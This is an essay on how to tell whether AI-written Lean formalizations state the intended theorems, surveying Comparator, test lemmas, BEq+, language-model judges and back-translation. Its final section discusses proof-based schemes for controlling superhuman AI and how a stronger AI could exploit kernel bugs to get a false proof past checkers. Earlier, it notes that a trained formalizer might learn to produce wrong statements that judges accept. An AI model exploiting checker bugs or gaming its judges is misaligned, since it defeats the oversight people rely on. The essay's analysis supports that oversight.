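Anthropic's final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only powers, addition and comparison of natural numbers, and it includes the positivity conditions that Buzzard's false example lacks. A mathematician who knows a little Lean can check the statement in a minute. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days in the course of proving it. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and he reports in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out".

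Someone reading the final statement can ignore even large peculiarities of the proof. Buzzard explains that Anthropic's main argument works only for prime exponents from 17 up. An earlier Lean proof by other people handles the smaller odd primes, because it covers the odd "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 37. If nobody had covered the small exponents, Lean would not have accepted a theorem about every n ≥ 3.

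The intermediate theorems are harder to judge. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. A central step in the proof is that certain elliptic curves (curves given by a cubic equation) are "modular". The 1995 exposition that the Lean proof follows defines this geometrically, for example by the existence of a suitable map onto the curve from a standard curve called X₀(N). The Lean definition is numerical and requires a modular form (a highly symmetric function) whose coefficients match the numbers obtained by counting the curve's points modulo each prime, for all but finitely many primes.

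Asher's agents did not find a Lean theorem that connects this definition with the geometric one. This doesn't matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement doesn't mention modular curves. None of the differences that Asher investigated turned out to be an error. But someone who wanted to cite the same code for the claim that these elliptic curves are modular would have to read the definitions of modular forms, levels and point counts, and decide whether the Lean notion of "modular" is the one they need. That would take far longer than reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the repository, the compilation and the kernel check would be the same.

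### Four questions, and the Riemann hypothesis

Buzzard wrote his November post for people who are told that a theorem must be right because somebody checked it in Lean. He lists four questions to ask before accepting such a claim, particularly when AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on an AI-written website, quotes all four. A demanding test of the questions came eight days after the post.

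On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. So there was no written argument for referees to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result by answering Buzzard's questions:

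| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal statement? | The statement is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche both found that the proved theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. |
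| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | The official kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several third-party checkers all accepted the proof. |

Answering the last three questions takes computing power and care but little mathematics. When Buzzard first tried to compile the Fermat proof, he ran it in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib.

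The question about the statement is the one that needs a mathematician. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had answered it before the proof existed. One can write Mathlib's statement like this:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The code states that every complex number s where zeta is 0 has real part 1/2, except the known "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where zeta is infinite, because Lean assigns it a placeholder value there.

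All the difficulty is in the definition of `riemannZeta`. Most textbooks introduce zeta as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which is valid when s has real part greater than 1. If Mathlib used this sum as the definition everywhere, Lean would assign the value 0 wherever the sum fails to converge. Then s = 3/4 would count as a zero, and the formal Riemann hypothesis would be false. Requiring s to have real part greater than 1 would avoid this but make the statement vacuous, because zeta has no zeros there.

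Mathlib instead defines zeta on the whole complex plane by a less familiar route. It also contains proofs that the function equals the sum where the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. A reader can therefore check those two theorems instead of following the definition line by line.

### Can a proof vouch for its own definitions?

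The classification of finite simple groups had no such head start. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the list as the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no pattern. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, and Axiom's agents took 24 days to produce a Lean version.

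Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib. The Lean statement takes its definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He still thinks the statement is probably right, and says "by far the strongest evidence" for this is that Axiom's code proves it.

This looks like a bad argument, since faulty statements of open problems are so often the ones that get proved. A small example shows why it works better for a classification. There are exactly two groups with four elements. One is C₄, the rotations of a square. The other is the Klein four-group, the symmetries of a rectangle that isn't a square. So the following theorem is true:

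*Every group with four elements is a copy of C₄ or of V,* where V is the Klein four-group.

Suppose that Lean already has C₄ and an AI system has to define V.

| Definition of V | The formal theorem |
|---|---|
| The symmetries of a non-square rectangle | True, as intended |
| C₄ again, by mistake | False, because the Klein four-group isn't on the list |
| Any group with an even number of elements | True but trivial |

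A proof rules out the mistake in the second row, because a false theorem has no proof, but it doesn't rule out the mistake in the third.

The same reasoning applies to the sporadic groups. The largest of them, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and few people could tell from a page of code whether it was defined correctly. But if a typo turned the definition into that of some other group, the real Monster, which Robert Griess constructed in 1980, would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The Lean theorem would then be false, so it could not be proved.

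Mathematicians know 26 different sporadic groups, none of which belongs to the infinite families. If the theorem is true and the infinite families are defined correctly in Lean, each of these 26 groups must match one of the sporadic entries in the list. If there are 26 such entries and each describes a single group, then every entry is one of the intended groups, and the only possible error left in them is swapped names.

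This reduces the reading considerably. Someone who accepts the proof has to verify just that the definition of the Monster describes only one group, which is usually much easier than verifying the definition itself.

Several mistakes would survive, though, and a reader has to look for them:

- **A family could be too broad.** The groups of Lie type are mostly groups of matrices over finite fields. If one definition admitted *every* group of such matrices, the theorem would be trivial, because any finite group has a copy made of matrices with entries 0 and 1.
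- **The list could contain extra groups.** If the Lean theorem asserts only that every finite simple group is on the list, it stays true when somebody adds groups that aren't simple. For example, the alternating groups could start at four symbols instead of five.
- **A duplicate could hide an error.** The alternating group on five symbols is also a group of 2 × 2 matrices over the field with four elements. If the Lean definition of that matrix group were wrong, the alternating group would still be on the list, so the theorem would still be true.

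An extra group would spoil the list as a reference but wouldn't affect most uses of the theorem. The more serious error would be a family so broad that it made the theorem worthless. The work on the proof gives some evidence against this. Axiom reports that the formalization exposed many small problems in the published literature, such as errors in tables and missing hypotheses, and 34 more noteworthy ones that needed resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. If one of the families had included every finite group, none of this work would have been necessary. An AI system can overlook an easy proof, but dozens of agents worked on the theorem for 24 days and would have had many chances to find this one.

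Comparing the definitions with a separate set would be a more direct check. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026), posted a month before Axiom's announcement, builds eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves in Lean how many elements they have and that they are simple. A Lean proof that these groups are copies of the ones in Tau Ceti would rule out extra groups and swapped names for every entry the two share. It would not cover the other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster.

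### A conjecture that nobody has proved

None of this helps with the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. According to the conjecture, certain features of such a shape's topology, called Hodge classes, all come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. Stating this requires the "cycle class map", which assigns a class to each smaller shape. Mathlib doesn't have this map, which is one reason the version proposed for Formal Conjectures relies on so much new code.

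Suppose a mistake in the code made the cycle class map always return 0. Then the formal conjecture would be false even for simple shapes. The complex projective plane, for instance, has a nonzero Hodge class that comes from a line, and no combination of zeros can equal it. A prover would find this disproof quickly. If the mistake were instead in the definition of the classes, so that every shape had only the class 0, the formal conjecture would be trivially true, and a prover would find that proof just as quickly.

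So a quick success here would be a reason to suspect the definitions. A proof supports a definition if a correct definition would make a proof likely and an incorrect one would make it unlikely. The classification meets both conditions. Human mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so everyone expected a faithful Lean version to be provable, and most mistakes in the list would have made the Lean statement false. A famous open conjecture usually meets neither condition.

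A partial result is a more useful check on the definitions than a sudden proof of the whole conjecture. In the 1920s, Solomon Lefschetz proved the case where the smaller shapes have one dimension less than the shape around them. A Lean proof of that case, using the proposed definitions, would rule out a cycle class map that always returns 0. It would not rule out definitions that make every class 0, because the known case would then be trivially true too. To rule those out, someone would also have to prove that a particular shape has a nonzero class.

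As AI systems produce more libraries like Tau Ceti, more theorems will rest on definitions that nobody has read. Earlier in 2026, Min and colleagues wrote that no method attempted to automate the lower levels of the tower, so this has changed fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a poor one would probably do "lasting damage". Such damage seems most likely to come from definitions, because later authors may build on a bad one for years. When a definition enters Mathlib, experts review it once and every later reader benefits. Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem aims partly to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and that work is still needed after Anthropic's proof.

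### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Human formalizers faced the same difficulty before AI systems could write such code. The theorem that Scholze proposed in 2020 belongs to condensed mathematics, a new framework for combining algebra with topology. Min and colleagues point out that the team had to formalize large parts of that framework before it could state the theorem.

The final statement was only a few lines long, but hardly anyone outside the project could have worked through all the definitions it depended on. The team therefore put the statement in a short file of its own and added a folder of examples, which were Lean proofs that the new definitions had the properties mathematicians would expect. An outsider could read a few familiar facts about each definition and rely on the kernel for the rest. Unlike most of Erdős's problems, the theorem also had a proposer who could be consulted.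 Scholze had posed it himself and followed the project, so he could tell the team whether the Lean version was what he meant.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Such care is hard to keep up across hundreds of results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with Lean code for some of them. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes rules for revising and citing the papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, of which OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63%. They also reported that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

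Buzzard writes that the collection has 722 papers and that around 45% of them, or about 325, came with Lean code. Later in the same post he mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40% of 722. He doesn't explain the difference. The 45% may be a rough estimate, or several papers may deal with the same theorem, which would make the count of papers higher than the count of theorems. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42%, but this doesn't settle the matter, since they may be counting problems rather than papers. The 290 is the better figure to use because it is a count and Buzzard bases his next observation on it.

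He observed that for about 38 of the 290 papers, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. His example is paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture. The conjecture dates from 1960 and concerns local rings, which algebraists use to study a shape near a single point. The multiplicity of a local ring is a number that measures roughly how badly the shape behaves at that point. Lech conjectured that if one local ring R maps to another, S, in a well-behaved way (technically, if the map is "flat"), then the multiplicity of R is at most that of S.

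The paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but it isn't Lech's conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on Mastodon, believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard says the company only supplied some Lean code with each paper, and his impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. In the Lech example, the Lean statement may be a faithful version of Corollary 5.4, and comparator could confirm that the code proves it. The error would be the reader's assumption that Lean code attached to a paper proves the result in the paper's title.

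Without these cases, about 250 theorems remain, roughly one for every three papers. Buzzard wrote in November that, for many of these theorems, people had not yet answered all four of his questions, but that he had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail. By then, three papers in the collection had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with the formalized results being more reliable, but it is very weak evidence, because most of the papers have no Lean code and the three retractions had the same cause.

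## Which tests catch an unfaithful statement?

People can't read every definition behind hundreds of AI-written theorems, so they rely on tests that find some of the errors. Some tests compare a formal statement with something people already trust, such as an earlier statement or a few known facts. Others use a prover or a language model to look for errors.

### Fixing the statement in advance

Comparator checks a submitted proof (the solution) against a trusted statement (the challenge). It compiles and exports the two files separately in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change on the computer. It then compares the statements and definitions and checks the axioms and the proof.

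Lean's *Comparator* relies on a working sandbox and a correct kernel. According to its documentation page, the user must also control or trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the solution beforehand. Under these conditions, Comparator catches any change the solver makes to the statement, including an added hypothesis or an altered definition. It can't catch an error that was in the challenge from the start, which is why the false "Goldbach" theorem passed.

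A challenge can also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, such as a number greater than 37. Comparator checks the answer's type and the proof, but a person has to judge whether the answer is informative.

Comparator is most useful when the statement was written before the proof, because then nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Two famous problems met this condition in 2026.

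The Jacobian conjecture states that every polynomial map on complex space whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The determinant measures how a map stretches volume near each point. For example, the map (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse is the polynomial map (x, y) ↦ (x − y², y). Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with Anthropic's Claude Fable, and that it was short enough for other mathematicians to verify easily. The Formal Conjectures repository already had a Lean version of the conjecture, and a Lean proof in the repository confirmed that it is false.

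The Hopf problem is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning a set of complex coordinate patches that cover it and fit together smoothly in the sense of complex calculus. Alpöge announced that it does. Boris Alexeev then published a Lean proof of the statement already in Formal Conjectures.

Both problems have close variants that are much easier. If a Lean version of the Jacobian conjecture allowed arithmetic modulo 2, the map x ↦ x + x² would refute it, because its derivative is 1 + 2x = 1 but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A version of the Hopf problem that required only an "almost complex" structure, which is a consistent way to multiply tangent vectors by i, would have been solved by the 1940s. Someone who wrote the statement and the proof together could accidentally state one of these easier problems instead.

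An old statement can still be wrong, as the repository's hundreds of repairs show. People could also check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without Lean, which is good evidence that the formal disproof concerns the real conjecture. A complex structure on a sphere is much harder to check by hand, so confidence in the Hopf result depends more on the Lean definitions.

OpenAI took the Navier–Stokes statement from the *Formal Conjectures* repository and adapted only its imports, labels, namespace and notation. The AI system that proved blow-up therefore did not choose the statement it had to prove.

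To keep such targets fixed, the project publishes frozen snapshots of its statements and corrects errors only in the next version. This makes it clear which statement a prover attempted, but known errors stay in the older snapshots.

### Test lemmas

New definitions are the hardest part of a formal statement to check. People or AI systems can test a definition by proving simple known facts about it, called test lemmas. For example, they could test a definition of "prime" by proving that 7 satisfies it and 9 doesn't.

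Such tests would have caught two of the faulty definitions in Formal Conjectures. The definition of polynomials with odd coefficients excluded every polynomial, so any attempt to prove that 1 + x satisfies it would have failed. The definition of polynomial growth excluded the integers, the standard first example of a group with that property.

Examples that should fail the definition are just as important as examples that should satisfy it, because a definition that every object satisfies would pass every test that only checks whether an example qualifies.

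The repository contains 2,144 test statements and 608 that develop basic properties of new definitions. Together they make up 36.4% of its statements. Of the tests, 2,109 have a proof. The other 35 provide no assurance until someone proves them.

The tests are also unevenly spread. Including textbook facts, the OEIS part of the repository has 1,455 supporting statements for 345 research statements, or about four for each. The Erdős part has 654 for 2,770, or about one for every four. Integer sequences are easy to test because the catalogue lists their first terms. Simple facts that test a definition about infinite sets or graphs are often harder to find.

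For AlphaProof Nexus, each of the 492 OEIS conjectures had to pass a check against the sequence's listed terms before being included. For example, the largest number of regions one can make in a circle by joining n points on its edge begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31. A translator might wrongly define this sequence as 2^(n−1), which matches the first five terms but fails at the sixth, so the check would need at least six terms to catch the error.

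A Lean statement can misstate a conjecture even when it defines the sequence correctly. If the OEIS conjecture is that all terms after the tenth are even, and the Lean version is that some term after the tenth is even, a test of the sequence's first terms passes either way. People therefore also had to review the results. The 44 successes that Tsoukalas and colleagues report had passed both the tests and the review, so we can't tell from that number how much the tests contributed.

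Test lemmas can't distinguish between meanings that agree on every tested example. Formal Conjectures defines the natural density of a set and includes a proof about the density of the even numbers. That density is 1/2 whether it is natural, lower or upper density, so this test could not have exposed the ambiguity in Erdős Problems 125 and 741. A test using the numbers with an odd number of digits would distinguish the three meanings, but someone would still have to decide which one Erdős meant.

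### Trying to prove and disprove the statement

A prover that works on the statement itself can find cases that nobody thought to cover with a test lemma. Formal Conjectures runs AlphaProof regularly on the whole repository, and also on new submissions before accepting them. If AlphaProof quickly disproves a widely believed statement or proves one that has been open for decades, a person looks for a mistake in the formalization.

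In a trial of AlphaProof, the computer scientist Talia Ringer saw the system disprove a lemma, and the disproof exposed a faulty definition. The lemma may still have been true of the objects its writers had in mind, even though it was false of the objects the code defined.

A disproof usually comes with a counterexample, which often points to the mistake. If a prover refutes a claim about sets of numbers up to N by taking N = 1, the reader will suspect that the claim was meant for large N. A suspiciously easy proof is harder to interpret, but one useful sign of a mistake is a hypothesis that the proof never uses. The third version of the extreme value theorem, with its quantifiers swapped, can be proved without continuity or compactness, although any proof of the actual theorem must use both.

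Disproving a formal statement can also refute the original conjecture, as with the Jacobian conjecture. Checking the counterexample against the original problem, outside Lean, shows whether it does. Alpöge's polynomial map passes this check, but a counterexample that relies on Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 refutes only the formal statement.

A statement may still be wrong even if a prover can neither prove nor disprove it. AlphaProof disproved none of the four unprovable statements in the Formal Conjectures audit, despite ten runs with up to 16,000 search steps per attempt. A statement can also be slightly too weak but still very hard to prove, in which case attempts to prove and disprove it both fail and the error goes undetected.

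### Comparing two formalizations

If two people formalize the same theorem independently and their versions turn out to be equivalent, each version supports the other. BEq+, a program by Poiroux and colleagues, automates this comparison for benchmarks. It takes a reference formalization and a new candidate, ignores any proofs, and tries to derive each statement from the other. To derive a target T from a given statement G, it tries three methods in order:

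1. Lean searches for a one-line proof of T. BEq+ accepts the proof only if it uses G.
2. Lean matches the conclusion of G with the conclusion of T, then tries to derive the hypotheses of G from those of T with a few automatic tactics.
3. Lean adds the conclusion of G as an intermediate fact, proves what this requires, and tries to finish the proof of T from there.

The candidate passes if BEq+ succeeds in both directions. Suppose G and T have the same conclusion about a natural number n, but G assumes n ≠ 0 and T assumes n > 0. To prove T from G, once the conclusions are matched, Lean only has to show that n > 0 implies n ≠ 0, which it does automatically. The other direction works the same way.

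The methods are weak on purpose, since a strong prover could make two unrelated theorems look the same by proving each from scratch. For the same reason, BEq+ requires the one-line proof to use G.

Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on 3,752 machine translations that people had labeled as right or wrong. Of the translations it accepted, 98.0% were right, but it accepted only 48.3% of the right ones. So an acceptance is strong evidence that a translation is right, but a rejection is weak evidence that it is wrong. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* reports a later test on groups of pairs from this collection, in which BEq+ accepted 60.7% of the "consensus-equivalent" pairs and 0.1% of the inequivalent pairs. The paper also notes that a rejection may mean only that Lean failed to find a proof.

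BEq+ is better at ranking translators than at measuring how accurate they are. Across 65 combinations of model and method, its scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human scores, compared with 0.655 for the share of translations that compiled. But BEq+ put the accuracy of the best version of GPT-4o at 23.4%, while people put it at 45.1%.

The rejections become a bigger problem in research mathematics, where statements often come with their own definitions. *Fyan* (2026), which presents a system for people and AI to formalize whole documents together, reports that BEq+ can fail to match a reference with a copy that differs only in the name of one newly declared structure. Lean treats the two structures as separate objects, and BEq+ doesn't look for a correspondence between them. Of 143 reference files in a benchmark from theoretical computer science, 91 introduce such definitions. A comparison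 system had five successes under BEq+ there, all among the other 52 files, which would happen by chance only about once in 180 times.

Another rejected candidate in the same benchmark computed an average. The reference relied on Lean's rule that division by zero gives 0, while the candidate treated the empty case separately and set it to 0. A short proof by cases, empty and nonempty, shows that the two agree, but BEq+ doesn't try case splits.

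BEq+ can also be too lenient when the reference is easy to prove. Suppose the reference states that n + 0 = n for every n, and the candidate states only that 5 + 0 = 5. The candidate follows from the reference as a special case. The reference also counts as following from the candidate, because Lean can prove the reference without using the candidate. *AIProver* describes this weakness. It uses the same tactics but records the two directions separately and gives a candidate half marks if only one can be proved. The separate results also show whether the candidate is stronger or weaker than the reference.

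*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that replaces the single reference statement with several smaller statements called shadows. The candidate has to imply each shadow, and the shadows together have to imply the candidate. For the claim that a number is divisible by 6, the shadows could be that it is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. If the candidate doesn't imply one of the shadows, that shadow shows which part of the meaning is missing.

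*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) deals with sentences that have no single right translation. The method places the sentence between a formal statement strong enough to guarantee it and one that it certainly implies. Whatever lies between them is the remaining ambiguity, and more candidates or more context can only reduce it. Erdős Problem 125 is a good example, though not one from the paper. Its "positive density" could mean natural, lower or upper density. If A + B has positive natural density, it has positive density in all three senses, and if it has positive density in any of them, it has positive upper density. So proving the natural-density version or disproving the upper-density version would have settled the question under every reading. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the lower-density version, which lies between these two, so the upper-density reading remained open.

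All these comparisons depend on a correct reference. If the reference is wrong, BEq+ is also likely to reject correct candidates, so Poiroux and colleagues had to correct ProofNet before using it. BEq+ suits benchmarks better than new theorems, which don't have a reference yet.

### Language models as judges

Language-model judges need no reference statement, and many systems now use a judge during translation. The model writes a statement, the judge critiques it, and the model writes a new version.

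Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, trained one model to write a formal statement, critique it, and revise it until the critique finds no more problems. During training, the final statement earned a reward only if it compiled and a second model judged it faithful. A third model checked the critiques, to keep the first from approving its own statements without properly checking them. On four benchmarks, ReForm scored an average of 22.6 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier systems.

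Those scores depend on a language-model judge, so the researchers also tested judges on 859 human-written statements with expert labels. The best judge was right 85.8% of the time, but a judge that approved every statement would have been right about 74% of the time. That baseline is calculated from the error rates the experts found, 16.4% in miniF2F (488 statements) and 38.5% in ProofNet (371 statements), whose combined size matches the 859 tested.

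The researchers argue that ReForm's advantage is far too large for errors by the judge to explain. The argument is convincing if the judge makes the same mistakes on every system's output. But ReForm was trained on a judge's verdicts, so it may have learned to write statements that judges accept, including some that are wrong.

Turing Agent, from November 2026, gives the reviewing model more information. One agent searches the existing libraries for definitions, writes any that are missing, and produces the formal statement. It then compares the prose with the Lean statement and the full text of each new definition, looking for changes in the assumptions, quantifiers or conclusion. Other agents start on the proof only after this review, and they can't change the main theorem. On 143 problems from theoretical computer science, nearly all of its statements compiled, but only about 57–62% counted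 as faithful despite the review. General coding agents using the same underlying models did much worse.

### When an extra judge makes things worse

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, show that adding another judge can do harm as well as help. If the judge rejects a correct statement, the statement goes back for revision, and the revised version may be wrong and still pass.

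They prove limits on this effect, assuming that both versions of the system receive the same series of attempts. Suppose that out of 1,000 problems, a system without the new judge returns 600 correct statements and 100 wrong ones, and fails on the rest. The new judge rejects 10% of the correct statements and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. At best, the system now returns only the 40 wrong statements that the judge accepts. At worst, it returns 160 wrong statements, because each of the 120 statements that the judge rejects (60 correct and 60 wrong) may be replaced by a wrong one that passes.

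In their experiments, a judge that compared individual statements with the source filtered out more errors of meaning than the other judges. Their system, however, kept any revision that made progress with the proof assistant, even when a judge had already correctly flagged it as changing the meaning.

### Back-translation and shared misreadings

In back-translation, a model turns the Lean code back into prose, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This lets people who can't read Lean take part in the review, but the step from Lean to prose is the weak point.

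The false "Goldbach" theorem shows how translating Lean code back into prose can miss an error. Suppose a model has to express p + q = n and writes p + q − n = 0 in the natural numbers. Lean replaces negative results with 0 there, so the statement actually means p + q ≤ n. If the same model translates the code back, it may make the same mistake and write "p plus q equals n", which matches the original prose but not the Lean statement.

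A judge that reads the Lean code directly can make the same mistake. If two models each miss 10% of errors, both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they misread the same things. Using a different model as judge should help, but models trained on similar text probably share some misreadings. Xu and colleagues used one company's model to write the statements and another's to criticize them, but they used the model that wrote the statements for the final grades, so their scores may be too high.

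Automated checks for faithfulness call for caution because they can disagree with human judgment. In a 2025 study of miniF2F, cited in *SemantEq*, Yousefzadeh and Cao found a large disagreement between a back-translation judge and manual review. A larger failure came in spring 2026, when Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Among the Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which Meta said it had formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Another, Brian Nugent, found that the successes in algebraic geometry were results that Mathlib already contained. These comments on individual books are not an audit of the whole collection, but a working review should have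 caught such errors.

### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of any automatic translator. Their example is a textbook passage with a hidden assumption. The author writes down a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

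The remark is school algebra if r exists, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for at least one n. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n there is no such n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always give a solution. A Lean version can compile anyway. Lean gives the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers the junk value 0, so r becomes 1 and the identity holds. Bastounis and colleagues count this as a mistranslation because the passage refers to a number that doesn't exist, and they think a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it.

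To know when to refuse, the translator has to decide whether n exists for whatever polynomial the author chose. This is related to the halting problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do in every case. Polynomial equations are just as difficult, because for every computer program there is a polynomial p in nine unknowns for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. So deciding whether n exists can amount to deciding whether a program runs forever on at least one input.

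A device that solves the halting problem could determine whether the program stops on input 0, then on input 1, and so on. This search would find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one, but otherwise it would never end or give an answer. Bastounis and colleagues prove that every other method also fails for some polynomials, even with the help of such a device. By adding more layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of n, they obtain versions of the problem that stronger and stronger devices cannot solve. This is what they mean by their informal claim that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computational problem.

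The theorem shows that no single program gives the right answer for every polynomial, but it doesn't show that any particular theorem is hard to translate. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, doesn't mention any number whose existence is in doubt. Similarly, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet AI systems have proved many hard theorems.

The theorem also covers only translators that always give either a faithful translation or a refusal, not those that may answer "I can't tell whether this number exists." A translator could also make the assumption visible by stating that the identity holds for every n that is the smallest number with the required property. That statement makes sense whether or not such an n exists, and Lean can prove it immediately. Whether it is faithful is debatable, since the textbook takes the existence of n for granted,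 but readers can see the assumption.

The difficulty isn't specific to AI, since a human translator would face the same polynomials. Most ambiguity in real cases is of a different kind. The word "density" had three possible meanings, and a specialist could choose one, or write down all three, without solving anything like the halting problem. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a perfect automatic translator, but it gives no estimate of how often translators will fail on ordinary mathematics.

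### What each method can find

No single method covers every kind of error, and errors in the source text are the hardest to catch:

| Method | False in an edge case | Too weak or vacuous | Definition with the wrong meaning | Source text wrong or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Only if the solver caused it | Only if the solver caused it | Only if the solver caused it | No |
| Test lemmas | If a test covers the case | If a tested definition is the cause | Often | No |
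| Attempted disproof | Often | No | If it makes the statement false | Sometimes |
| Attempted proof | No | If the proof is easy | If it makes the statement easy | Sometimes |
| BEq+ with a correct reference | Yes | Usually, but less reliably for easy theorems | Usually, but it also rejects many correct definitions | No |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if it sees the definition | Sometimes |
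| Back-translation | Sometimes, but it can hide junk values | Sometimes | Only if the prose reveals the difference | Rarely |

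## Is checking the statement enough to rely on a stronger AI's proofs?

People could accept the Riemann hypothesis without reading 17 million lines of Lean, because kernels checked the proof and mathematicians had already checked the short statement. Some AI safety researchers want to divide the work in the same way to control AI systems far more capable than people. People would accept such a system's work only with a proof that a simple program can check, so they wouldn't need to understand or trust the system itself.

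### Proofs as a way to control AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea for software and machines. They argue that no AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and that checking a proof takes little computation. They cite the proof system MetaMath, whose checker is only 300 lines of Python. In their plan, an AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware runs only programs that have such a proof. The specification formally describes what the program must do, so it has the same role as the formal statement of a theorem. The AI may not write the checker, and people keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

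In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this way of programming "vericoding". He reported that AI systems succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified software. These rates measure how often the AI met a specification, whether or not the specification was right.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the plan to an AI's effects on the physical world. In their version, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. They add that people need to understand only the verifier's code, not the AI or the proof.

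Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. An authority publishes a rule as a formal condition φ(x, y) on an input x and an answer y. The AI returns y with a proof that the condition holds, and the user checks the proof and records it before acting on the answer. One of their case studies is computing taxes. They leave aside whether φ expresses the law correctly and whether x is genuine. If a taxpayer omits half their income, the proof of the resulting tax bill is still valid.

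All of these proposals rest on four premises:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal statement means what people think it means.
3. People can confirm this even though the AI is more capable than they are.
4. The statement covers what people care about.

### Can a stronger AI fool the checker?

The fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers by exploiting two unrelated bugs. According to de Moura, Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were discovered at nearly the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them. If so, better models will find more, and an AI could get a false theorem accepted by using bugs that the developers had not yet found.

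But the developers can use the same models to search for bugs, and each independently written kernel is another program that a false proof would have to get past. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels expose bugs.

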